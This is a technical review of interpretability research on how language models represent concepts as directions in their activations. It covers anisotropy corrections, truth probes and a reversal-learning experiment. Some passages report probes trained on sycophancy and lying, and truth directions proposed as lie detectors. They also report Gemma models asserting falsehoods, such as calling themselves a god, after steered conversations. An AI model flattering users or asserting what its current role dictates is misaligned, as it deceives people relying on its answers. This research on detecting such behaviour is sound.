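Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine of random pairs in 21 open models and the number of principal components that hold 98 per cent of the variance. The average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers they compared. It is 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but 98 per cent of the variance is spread over 3,477 components in OPT and two in Qwen3.

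Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so these numbers separate the effect of a shared mean from that of high-variance directions. OPT's high cosine comes mostly from a shared mean, which cancels in offsets. Qwen3 also has extreme variance in two directions, which can remain in offsets. The average cosine can also miss anisotropy. Vectors scattered evenly in both directions along a single line have an average cosine of 0, although they fill only one dimension.

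A few tokens can account for most of the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 2,557 in a coordinate where the others are near 0. With the LLaMA2-7B numbers, that coordinate's variance is about 65,000, while the variances of all the ordinary coordinates add up to about 370. More than 99 per cent of the variance would then lie in one direction, along which 99 per cent of the tokens barely differ. Finding that two components explain most of the variance therefore doesn't show that offsets between ordinary tokens lie in a plane.

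Models differ widely in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Unlike Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models needed very few principal components in their middle layers. In those layers, probes for grammatical inflection stayed accurate, but steering with average offsets worked less well. Li and Subramani judged steering by whether it changed a probe's answer, so its effect on the text the models write is unknown.

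### What each correction may destroy

All the common corrections change the vectors before computing the cosine:

| Correction | What it removes | What it may miss or destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | The shared component | Leaves high-variance coordinates in place |
| Standardizing (also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation) | Differences in scale between coordinates | Shrinks a concept that causes much of a coordinate's variance |
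| Removing top principal components | Dominant directions, even if they are spread over many coordinates | Deletes any concept in those directions |
| Whitening (rescaling so that all directions have equal variance) | All differences in variance, and correlations between coordinates | Amplifies noise in weak directions, and needs more vectors than coordinates |
| Rank correlation | The influence of extreme values | Discards the sizes of all differences |

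Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections, all but whitening, by comparing the resulting similarities with people's ratings of word pairs. Standardizing was the most reliable and improved every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Rank correlation helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing. These tests measure similarity between words, so a correction that improves the match with people's ratings may still distort the angle between offsets.

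In the worked example with the points (±2, ±2, ±1) and noise of standard deviation 1, the variances of the three coordinates over the whole data set are 5, 5 and 2. Standardizing turns the s-offsets (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2) into (1.79, 0, 1.41) and (1.79, 0, −1.41), and the parallelism score falls from 0.6 to 0.23. This happens because s itself causes most of the variance in the first coordinate, so standardizing shrinks the component that the two offsets share. Dividing by the scatter within each condition, which is 1 in every coordinate, would leave the score at 0.6. Removing the top two principal components would delete the first two coordinates and leave only the interaction, with a score of −1.

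Computing means, standard deviations and components on a large sample of other text is therefore safer. Even then, choosing a correction means choosing which directions should count as long. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is another such choice, based on the unembedding vectors.

The effect of these corrections also depends on the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared cosines for noun compounds before and after standardizing. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation between the original and standardized cosines was 0.96 on natural English sentences but only 0.65 on neutral ones.

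### Checks for a parallelism result

A high cosine between offsets is more convincing if it passes these checks:

1. The two inputs of each pair supply activations from the same kind of token. The first token is left out, and sentence averages don't mix different numbers of tokens.
2. The score is well above that of shuffled pairs from the same layer and the same data.
3. The score survives the removal of the one, three and five coordinates that contribute most to it.
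4. The score stays high after standardizing with statistics from other text, and the researchers report both values.
5. A probe transfers to held-out conditions on standardized activations, where coordinates with large values have no advantage.
6. The average cosine of random activations and the number of components that hold most of the variance accompany the score, as Holmström and colleagues recommend for any geometric measure.

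A result that fails the third check may still be real, since outlier coordinates can contain information that the model uses. Researchers can test this by changing those coordinates while the model runs and seeing whether its output changes with the concept.

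## Binary concepts as directions in transformer activations

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person, as directions in their activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the phrase in three senses. The offsets between words that differ in a concept may point the same way, a linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector to an activation may change that concept and no other. Later experiments are easier to compare with four separate claims:

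1. The concept is decodable. A linear probe can tell its values apart in data like its training data.
2. The offsets are parallel. Changing the concept moves the activation in the same direction in every context.
3. The direction transfers. A probe trained in some contexts works in others.
4. The direction acts. Moving an activation along it changes the model's output as expected.

### Counterfactual pairs

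Park and colleagues define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in that concept and nothing else, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Their definitions apply to the model's last layer. Let h be the final activation for a context and u(y) the unembedding vector of word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h·u(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

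A concept has a direction p in the output space if, for every counterfactual pair, the offset between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of p. The log-odds of every pair are then a positive multiple of h·p. So if the offsets between words are parallel, a linear probe with weights p measures the concept.

A trained probe may differ from p. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender could partly detect French. The direction p comes from word pairs and does not contain this correlation.

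Steering changes the activation h but not the word vectors, so concept directions in the input space need a separate definition. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that differ in the probability of one concept but not of the others. A concept has a direction q in the input space if, for every such pair, the difference between the two activations is a positive multiple of q.

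Adding q to h changes the log-odds of any word pair by the dot product of q with that pair's offset. So q must have a positive dot product with its own concept's p and a zero dot product with the p of every concept that can vary independently. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if all combinations of their values exist. Gender and language are causally separable, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

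### The causal inner product

Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (2, 2) for "roi" and (4, 2) for "reine". The four words form a parallelogram, with a gender offset of (2, 0) and a language offset of (2, 2). Adding the gender offset to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 4, so the offset is a poor steering vector for gender even though it is the same in both languages. The correct direction to add is (1, −1), which raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

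The 45-degree angle between the two offsets does not affect the model's predictions. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every h by the transposed inverse of A, leaves all the dot products h·u(y) unchanged but can turn the 45 degrees into almost any other angle. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary cosines between unembedding offsets to reflect meaning.

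Park and colleagues therefore choose a causal inner product, ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, where the matrix M makes the output directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. M also converts a concept's output direction p into its input direction q, because Mp has a positive dot product with p and a zero dot product with the p of every causally separable concept, which are the two conditions on q.

To find M without measuring thousands of concepts, they use the vocabulary:

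1. Assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary list, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man.
2. The value of word y on a concept is q·u(y). If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, zero correlation between concepts 1 and 2 means q₁ᵀΣq₂ = 0.
3. Since q = Mp, this becomes p₁ᵀ(MΣM)p₂ = 0. The definition of M already requires p₁ᵀMp₂ = 0.
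4. If M is the inverse of Σ, then MΣM = M, and the two conditions become the same.

In the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender offset (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2), which points along the correct input direction (1, −1). Other matrices also satisfy the conditions, with one free number per concept, and Park and colleagues have no principle other than simplicity for choosing among them. Using the inverse of Σ amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors.

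### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most came from the BATS analogy set, and they added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and uncommon synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". They could use only words that the model treats as one token, which excluded "princess". This left between 4 word pairs (pronoun to possessive) and 63 (noun to plural) per concept. Some of the remaining tokens were ambiguous, such as the French word "est", which is also a piece of "estuary".

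They projected each pair's offset onto the average offset of all the other pairs, so that no offset could inflate its own score. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets aligned with the average much better than the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing to part (bus : seats), one of the lexicographic relations that also do badly in word embeddings.

Random word pairs are a weak baseline, however. Fournier and colleagues found that country-to-capital offsets in word embeddings align even when the pairs are shuffled, and country to capital is one of the concepts that passed in LLaMA-2. The experiment shows a shared direction but does not test whether it depends on pairing the words correctly.

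Under the causal inner product, the directions of most concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those of related concepts, such as ten about verb forms, were not. The ordinary inner product produced a similar pattern in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still produced this pattern, but the ordinary one did not.

They also tested whether concept directions could be used for measurement and intervention. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated the activations of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. To test intervention, they used 15 contexts in which the model's next word was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male-to-female input direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". At the largest steering strength,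 the five most probable words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

This is evidence for all four claims, but only for the last layer, where the model is linear up to the softmax, and for concepts with single-word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. Lee and colleagues add that the definition does not naturally cover features without an opposite, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

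Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. If a change of coordinates turns every activation x into Ax, an offset v becomes Av, but probe weights w have to be multiplied by the transposed inverse of A to give the same answers. The cosine between v and w is easy to compute, but its value depends on the coordinates. As an example of mixing such objects, they cite a well-known experiment on the direction for refusing requests. The researchers added the average offset to activations, which depends on its length, and also removed the component along it, which depends only on the line. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for one direction.

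### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to features such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite word. Adding the vector for "animal" to a context should make animal words more probable without making "dog" more probable relative to "eagle". The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. With a suitable origin, its dot product with all other words is zero. The shared value for animal words also fixes the vector's length, so features can be added and subtracted.

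Park and colleagues prove that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" is (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 0, 1). The offset from animal to bird, (0, 1, 0), and the offset from mammal to bird, (0, 1, −1), are both perpendicular to "animal". The theory is often summarized as child concepts lying at right angles to parent concepts, but the cosine between "bird" and "animal" is 0.89, because the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus an offset. The vectors for a set of categories such as bird, mammal and fish are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a triangle or a pyramid.

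They tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining 30 per cent had nearly the predicted projection onto that vector, and random words had a projection near zero. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words also fell to zero. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

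They also added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories and computed how the log-odds of word pairs changed:

| Added contrast | Change for words in that contrast | Contrast between child categories | Change for words in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal → reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal → food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete → player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

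The child contrasts stay the same on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, the odds for an individual pair often change about threefold. At the last layer, each change is the dot product of the added vector and a word offset, regardless of context. The changes therefore test the geometry of the word vectors, but not whether earlier layers use the hierarchy.

The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening in many dimensions produces this geometry almost automatically. In its tests, Park and colleagues' code produced similar right angles and polytopes for categories filled with random objects, for emotions such as joy and sadness, and for an untrained random unembedding matrix.

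Their argument starts from a model with as many dimensions as words, where whitening can make all word vectors perpendicular. For example, given six such vectors of length 1, the first three words can be grouped into a meaningless category called "blegg". In Park and colleagues' scaling, the vector for "blegg" is the average of those three word vectors. Its squared length is 1/3, and its dot product with each of the three is also 1/3, so the offset from "blegg" to each word is perpendicular to "blegg". Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero.

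Park and colleagues partly answer this with two published controls. In the first, they replace the parent with a random category, and the cosine moves far from zero. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated perpendicular vectors c and r of equal length give a cosine of −0.71 between c − r and r. In the second, they shuffle the word vectors. The right angles remained when they used all the words, as expected from the post's argument. When they estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of the words, the right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones. So "bird" contains a copy of "animal" that generalizes to new words, which random categories would not produce. The right angles between unrelated concepts are still weak evidence for anything the model has learned.

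Work from 2026 has begun testing hierarchies on newer models and in intermediate layers. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the vectors for individual Germanic or Romance languages form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) roughly perpendicular to the direction of the language family. This study also uses the causal inner product, so the objection about whitening applies to it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as an instance of a baseball player. Nava and Wyart's comparison suggests that middle layers will fit the theory less well than unembedding vectors do.

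### Relations between entities

A model could find a country's capital by adding a fixed "capital of" vector to its representation of the country. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, report that models sometimes do something close to this. They prompted models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters with a few examples of a task, such as naming capitals, capitalizing words or forming the past tense. For a variety of these tasks, a key part of the mechanism was an additive update to the residual stream, usually from a layer's feed-forward network.

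Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace the model's whole computation from subject to answer with a linear map plus a constant,

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the representation of the subject (Poland) and o that of the answer (Warsaw). They measured how often this approximation gave the same answer as the model. It beat random guessing and predicted the model's behaviour on most relations. A pure translation, o = s + b, did badly, as did leaving s unchanged.

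If W is not the identity matrix, the offset o − s equals (W − I)s + b and depends on the subject. Many relations in a transformer are therefore linearly decodable without having parallel offsets. Others were not linearly decodable by any method tested. For company to chief executive, no method reproduced the model's answer more than 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, named 69 chief executives correctly. This result is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' findings, because a computation can combine an additive step with nonlinear ones.

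A raw activation also contains much that is irrelevant to the relation. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", whose activation may record that the word starts with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is lower case, as well as that boats float. In this study, parallelogram arithmetic worked when activations were first projected onto a subspace for meaning. For surface tasks such as finding a word's first letter, arithmetic in a different subspace, derived from attention heads that copy tokens, was much more accurate than arithmetic on raw activations. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found little sign of parallelograms in the residual stream, since they compared unprojected activations. But better results in a subspace chosen for one kind of task don't show that the whole activation has parallel offsets.

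### Circular features

Concepts with a cyclic order are the strongest exceptions to one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a few learned directions, to search for features that no single direction can represent. It found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to do calendar arithmetic, such as finding which day comes two days after Saturday, so the circles affect the models' answers as well as being decodable.

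"One day later" has no constant offset on this circle, just as "one month later" has none on the circle of months in word embeddings. Yao and colleagues reply that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Circles are also compatible with a factorized code, in which the step from Monday to Tuesday is the same in every context.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines how the context and the weekday combine. It collected 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday, replaced that last word with each of the seven days in turn, and recorded the activation at layer 28. Comparing the seven activations for each passage shows whether the context has moved all the days by a similar amount. Without this comparison, an activation that such a shift has placed between Monday and Tuesday could be mistaken for an intermediate point in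 time. The title refers to the paper's disagreement with the 2024 study, which concluded that the circles represent time continuously.

### True and false statements

Transfer matters most in practice for truth, because a truth direction could serve as a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on the activations for true and false statements and tested them on other sets of statements. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, citing transfer between datasets and interventions on activations. The direction of their simplest probe, the mass-mean probe, is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones.

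*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of these results wording alone could explain. Classifiers given only the words of a statement were near chance on most datasets, so the probes had found more than word patterns. The paper also cites a clear failure in the original transfer results. Mass-mean probes trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" were right 7 per cent of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent in Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier got 0 per cent, because the same two numbers in the same order make one statement true and the other false.

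Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements. From layer 4 onward, they were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In middle layers, the same kind of probe generalized well.

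The four-point formula gives a possible explanation. Let s be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their product sc is then +1 when the claim without the "not" is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so sc = +1, and "Paris is in France" is true. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences gets negated ones backwards if the interaction term d is longer than the truth vector a. Early layers would show this pattern if they represented whether Paris is in France but had not yet combined this with the "not". In the number example, sc is +1 when the first number is larger. The figures for Llama-2 would then mean that d is longer than a in the 13-billion-parameter model and that the two are about equal in length in the larger one.

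The failures on negation may depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the choice of language model matters more than the type of probe, and tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. However, it counts transfer as successful whenever AUROC is above 0.5, which is chance level, so a probe can meet this criterion and still be of little use as a lie detector.

Transfer between tasks is harder. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained separate probes for correct answers on several tasks in Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes often failed on tasks other than their own. The higher the cosine similarity between two probes' weights, the better each worked on the other's task (a correlation of 0.59). The paper attributes the failures to low similarity, but the correlation doesn't establish this. Cosines between probe weights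 are also an indirect measure of whether the offsets agree, since the weights depend on the scatter in each dataset as well.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed on a general set of true and false statements, and probes trained on a form of lying with inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the same set, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

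So one direction works in every domain, but training a probe on one domain does not recover it, as the four-point formula predicts when a and d are both sizeable. The decodability claim then holds across all domains together, while the parallel-offsets claim fails. Fine-tuning can also change the geometry. The same study found that probes transferred better between sycophancy and other kinds of truth in base models than in the chat models made from them.

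### Directions that reverse during a conversation

All these experiments vary the statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and varied the preceding conversation. They appended yes-or-no questions to conversations, followed by either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded Gemma 3 27B's activation at that answer. A probe trained without any preceding conversation cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions. After a prompt declaring it "opposite day" and giving two examples of wrong answers, the two groups swapped sides of the probe's boundary.

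The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to separate factual from nonfactual answers in both cases. This is the remedy that worked across domains in Llama-3.3-70B. They then gave the model two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model describes the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe still classified general science questions correctly, but its classifications reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences).

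The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on general facts was 99 per cent without a conversation and 95 per cent after either one. It fell from 78 to 0 per cent on questions about chakras and from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness. Because the activations and answers changed together, the direction may represent what the model would assert in its current role. Two other results are consistent with this interpretation. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of the consciousness question, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. The representation changed much less after science fiction stories with similar content.

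Smaller Gemma models changed less, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Qwen3 14B gave a similar opposite-day result, but it answered the subtler questions too unreliably for the other tests. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, some deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

Adding the same vector at different points in a conversation could also change the model's behaviour in opposite ways, though not in every conversation tested. But the steering changed activations before the answer, while the probes read activations at the answer, so the experiment does not show that the reversed representations caused the reversed answers.

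## The neuroscience measures applied to language models

In the opposite-day experiment, the text before a question changed how the model's activations represented the answer. In a more controlled version of this situation, Zeng and Wang hid a rule in a long text and switched it without warning. They used the parallelism score (PS) and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) to test whether language models have a reusable direction for the current rule. Their behavioural test follows that of Courellis and colleagues.

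### Reversal learning as text

Each session uses four made-up words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". For each word, the correct response is either "left" or "right" and earns $25 or $5, while the other response earns nothing. There are two hidden contexts, and changing from one to the other reverses the correct response for every word. A session has up to 320 trials in 10 to 16 blocks, and the context changes with each new block, without notice in the text.

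The language model's prompt has one line for each completed trial, with the word, the response and the reward, and then a last line with only the new word. The model's answer is whichever of "left" and "right" gets the higher score as the next token. According to the paper's methods, the completed lines contain the correct response and its reward, whatever the model answered, so its mistakes never appear in the prompt. After a switch, the prompt shows one word with its new correct response, whereas people who did the same task online got $0 after a mistake and had to work out that the other response was now correct.

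One trial is enough to identify the new context, so the next trial with a word that has not appeared since the switch tests inference. Zeng and Wang pooled these trials over all the switches in a session and labelled the session inference-present if accuracy was significantly above one half, and inference-absent otherwise. The label is coarse. With 12 switches, a binomial test at the 5 per cent level requires at least 10 correct answers, so a session with nine counts as inference-absent.

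Eleven open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each did 30 sessions. Only 16.2 per cent of the sessions were inference-present, and the share rose with model size (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the parameter count). Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better, and people did better still. However, the comparison favours people because the human figure excludes the 17 of 58 participants whose overall accuracy was below 80 per cent.

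In inference-present sessions, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a switch, then recovered on the second to over 90 per cent in people and about 80 per cent in models. Zeng and Wang take the similar curves as evidence of a shared mechanism. But the sorting selected sessions for high accuracy on the second trial, so a steep recovery would appear whatever the mechanism was.

### The word as an interaction term

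Zeng and Wang recorded the open models' activations at two points in each trial, the last token before the new word and the last token before the response. They left out the embedding layer and the final layer, joined the vectors from all layers in between, and scaled the result to length 1. They kept only correct trials and sorted them into eight conditions by context, response and reward. Following Bernardi and colleagues, they computed the measures for all 35 balanced dichotomies.

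In this task, word identity and context cannot both be simple additive attributes alongside the response. Leave the reward aside, and let c be the context and r the correct response, each +1 or −1. A word that calls for "left" in one context calls for "right" in the other, so the product cr is the same for that word in both contexts. In the four-point formula

x(c,r) = m + c·a + r·b + cr·d

the interaction term d therefore separates one pair of words from the other pair.

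The context offsets for the same word are 2(a + b) and 2(a − b), depending on the pair the word belongs to. They are close to parallel only if the activation represents the response weakly compared with the context. The context offsets for the same response are 2(a + d) and 2(a − d), which are close to parallel only if the activation represents the word weakly compared with the context. Just before answering, a model has read the word and has to produce the response, so its context offsets are unlikely to be perfectly parallel.

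Zeng and Wang found support for this kind of interference. When they removed the directions that encode the current word, response and reward, the PS and CCGP for context partly recovered. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect. Bernardi and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for the loss of context transfer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

### Sessions with and without inference

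One analysis regroups the trials by word and context. A probe learns to tell the two contexts apart using one pair of words, and the CCGP is its accuracy on another pair. For word identity, the probe trains in one context and CCGP is its accuracy in the other. These are the results at the last token before the response:

| What the activations encode | Measure | Inference absent | Inference present |
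|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context | CCGP across words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context | PS | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identity | Decoding and CCGP across contexts | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Word identity | PS | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The offset between two words is nearly the same in both contexts, but the offset between the two contexts varies considerably from word to word. These results are compatible because the same interaction term can be small relative to the word vectors and large relative to the context vector.

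Zeng and Wang conclude that inference is associated with a more abstract code for context, not just one that is easier to decode. These numbers only partly support that conclusion. CCGP is almost as high as ordinary decoding in both groups, so even in sessions without inference, a context direction learned from one pair of words works nearly as well on another. With inference, CCGP is 0.096 higher, but decoding is also 0.074 higher. PS would also rise if the context signal became stronger relative to the noise.

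In the main analysis, which uses the eight conditions, CCGP for context was much lower, at 0.666 with inference and 0.576 without. The points are the same, since each word in each context has its own combination of response and reward, but the held-out conditions differ. The probe trains on three conditions from each context, and in 12 of the 16 splits the two held-out conditions involve different words. If the training set contains "baf" only in context 1 and "teq" only in context 2, the probe can use these words to identify the context, which gives the wrong answer on both held-out conditions. This shortcut may account for much of the gap.

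Model size is a more serious problem because larger models infer more often, so the inference-present group contains disproportionately many of their sessions. The permutation test shuffles the labels across all sessions without keeping each model's sessions together. Some or all of the difference between the groups could therefore come from differences between large and small models, such as one with 72 billion parameters and one with half a billion.

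A comparison within inference-present sessions avoids this problem. Context geometry, especially PS, was weaker on trials that the model got wrong. But on those trials the model was probably still using the old context, while the analysis labels them with the true one. This mismatch would lower the scores even if the model's own context code was just as regular.

### Context before the word appears

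At the last token before the new word, a probe decoded the context with 0.921 accuracy in inference-present sessions and 0.895 in inference-absent ones. CCGP was nearly as high, at 0.911 and 0.884. PS was 0.702 and 0.598.

The high CCGP is less informative than it seems. The model can't know the next word, and decoding accuracy for word identity was close to chance at this point. Apart from context, the eight conditions differ only in the coming response and reward, so their activations differ systematically only by context. Almost any probe that decodes context will therefore also work on held-out conditions.

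The analysis by pairs of words gave lower decoding accuracies at the same token, 0.794 with inference and 0.755 without. Its CCGP values were slightly higher, at 0.818 and 0.762. A probe should not normally do better on conditions it has not seen, so these estimates probably depend on how many trials each probe trains on. Differences of a few hundredths between the groups therefore deserve little weight.

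Even at the lower figures, the context can be decoded in sessions where the model fails to use it after a switch. A block has 15 to 32 trials, so most of the correct trials come well after a switch, when the text already contains several lines from the current context. The geometry therefore mostly describes activations from these later trials, although the sessions are sorted by how the model performs right after a switch. A sharper test would fit the context direction on late trials and measure how quickly activations move along it after a switch.

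### Depth and the hippocampus

Zeng and Wang also divided each network into three blocks of layers. The table gives two measures of context, one from each moment in the trial, with the inference-absent value first.

| Layers | Decoding after the word, eight conditions | PS before the word, pairs of words |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.346 → 0.449 | 0.167 → 0.226 |
| Middle | 0.708 → 0.711 | 0.373 → 0.457 |
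| Higher | 0.701 → 0.881 | 0.560 → 0.656 |

Word identity was nearly perfectly decodable in all three blocks. In deeper layers, context was easier to decode and its offsets were more parallel. After the word, the groups with and without inference differed most in the higher layers, where CCGP across words was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it, and PS was 0.451 without inference and 0.534 with it. Context geometry also strengthened in the higher layers as a session went on.

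Both lower-layer decoding values are below chance, so the significant difference of 0.103 between them is not evidence of more context information. Cross-validation can produce below-chance scores when the two classes have almost the same average, because leaving some trials out shifts the training averages away from those trials. In the lower layers the activation for "baf" is probably nearly the same in both contexts, so the two averages would be too.

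Zeng and Wang compared their language model results with neural recordings by Courellis and colleagues. While people were looking at a stimulus, the hippocampus represented both the context and the stimulus pair abstractly. Before the stimulus, it represented mainly the context abstractly, and did so mainly in sessions with inference. The models' activations after the word look similar, but before the word they encode the context whether or not inference occurs. Zeng and Wang suggest that the difference arises because a model has access to the full text of past trials.

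The resemblance therefore concerns which variables had transferable directions, and when. It is suggestive, but a network trained on the task could produce the same pattern without working as the hippocampus does. For example, the small digit network of Bernardi and colleagues produced abstract directions for parity and size.

### Training the geometry

Two interventions test whether the geometry helps cause inference. In one, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on new sessions with different made-up words. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training loss covered only the response and reward tokens and excluded the first trial after each switch, whose answer was unpredictable.

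The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Over all layers, PS for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666. So training on the task alone makes the context offsets more parallel. This doesn't show that the more parallel offsets improved the answers, since training could have caused both changes.

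The other intervention, GeoStruct, trains the geometry and has no next-token objective:

1. Collect the activation at the current word for every trial in a batch.
2. Average the activations that share the same true context, response and reward, which gives eight points.
3. Compute the four context offsets, each with response and reward held fixed, and do the same for response and for reward.
4. Penalize the angles between the offsets of the same attribute, and add up the three penalties.

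This raised the share of inference-present sessions to 43.2 per cent and accuracy on the first inference trial from 0.45 to 0.63. The effect depended on which layers the researchers applied the loss to. Accuracy rose by 0.048 for the lower layers, which was not significant after correction, by 0.166 for the middle layers and by 0.206 for the higher layers. All versions used the same kind of text and labels, so exposure to more sessions can't explain the gain alone.

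This is the best evidence that the geometry matters for inference, but the loss changes more than the geometry. Computing the loss requires the true context and correct response of every trial to form the eight averages. Offsets that contain only noise point in unrelated directions, so the model can lower the loss mainly by making activations differ consistently by context and by response. The training therefore rewards the model for representing the hidden context and the right answer, which could improve its answers even if the offsets had not become parallel. The context labels are also the information that the model is supposed to infer, although the paper says that the approach needs no additional annotations.

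The loss also pushes the interaction term d towards zero, because it compares contexts while holding the response fixed. When d is zero, a linear probe cannot read which pair the word belongs to. GeoStruct may therefore have worked partly by removing a strong word signal that interfered with the response.

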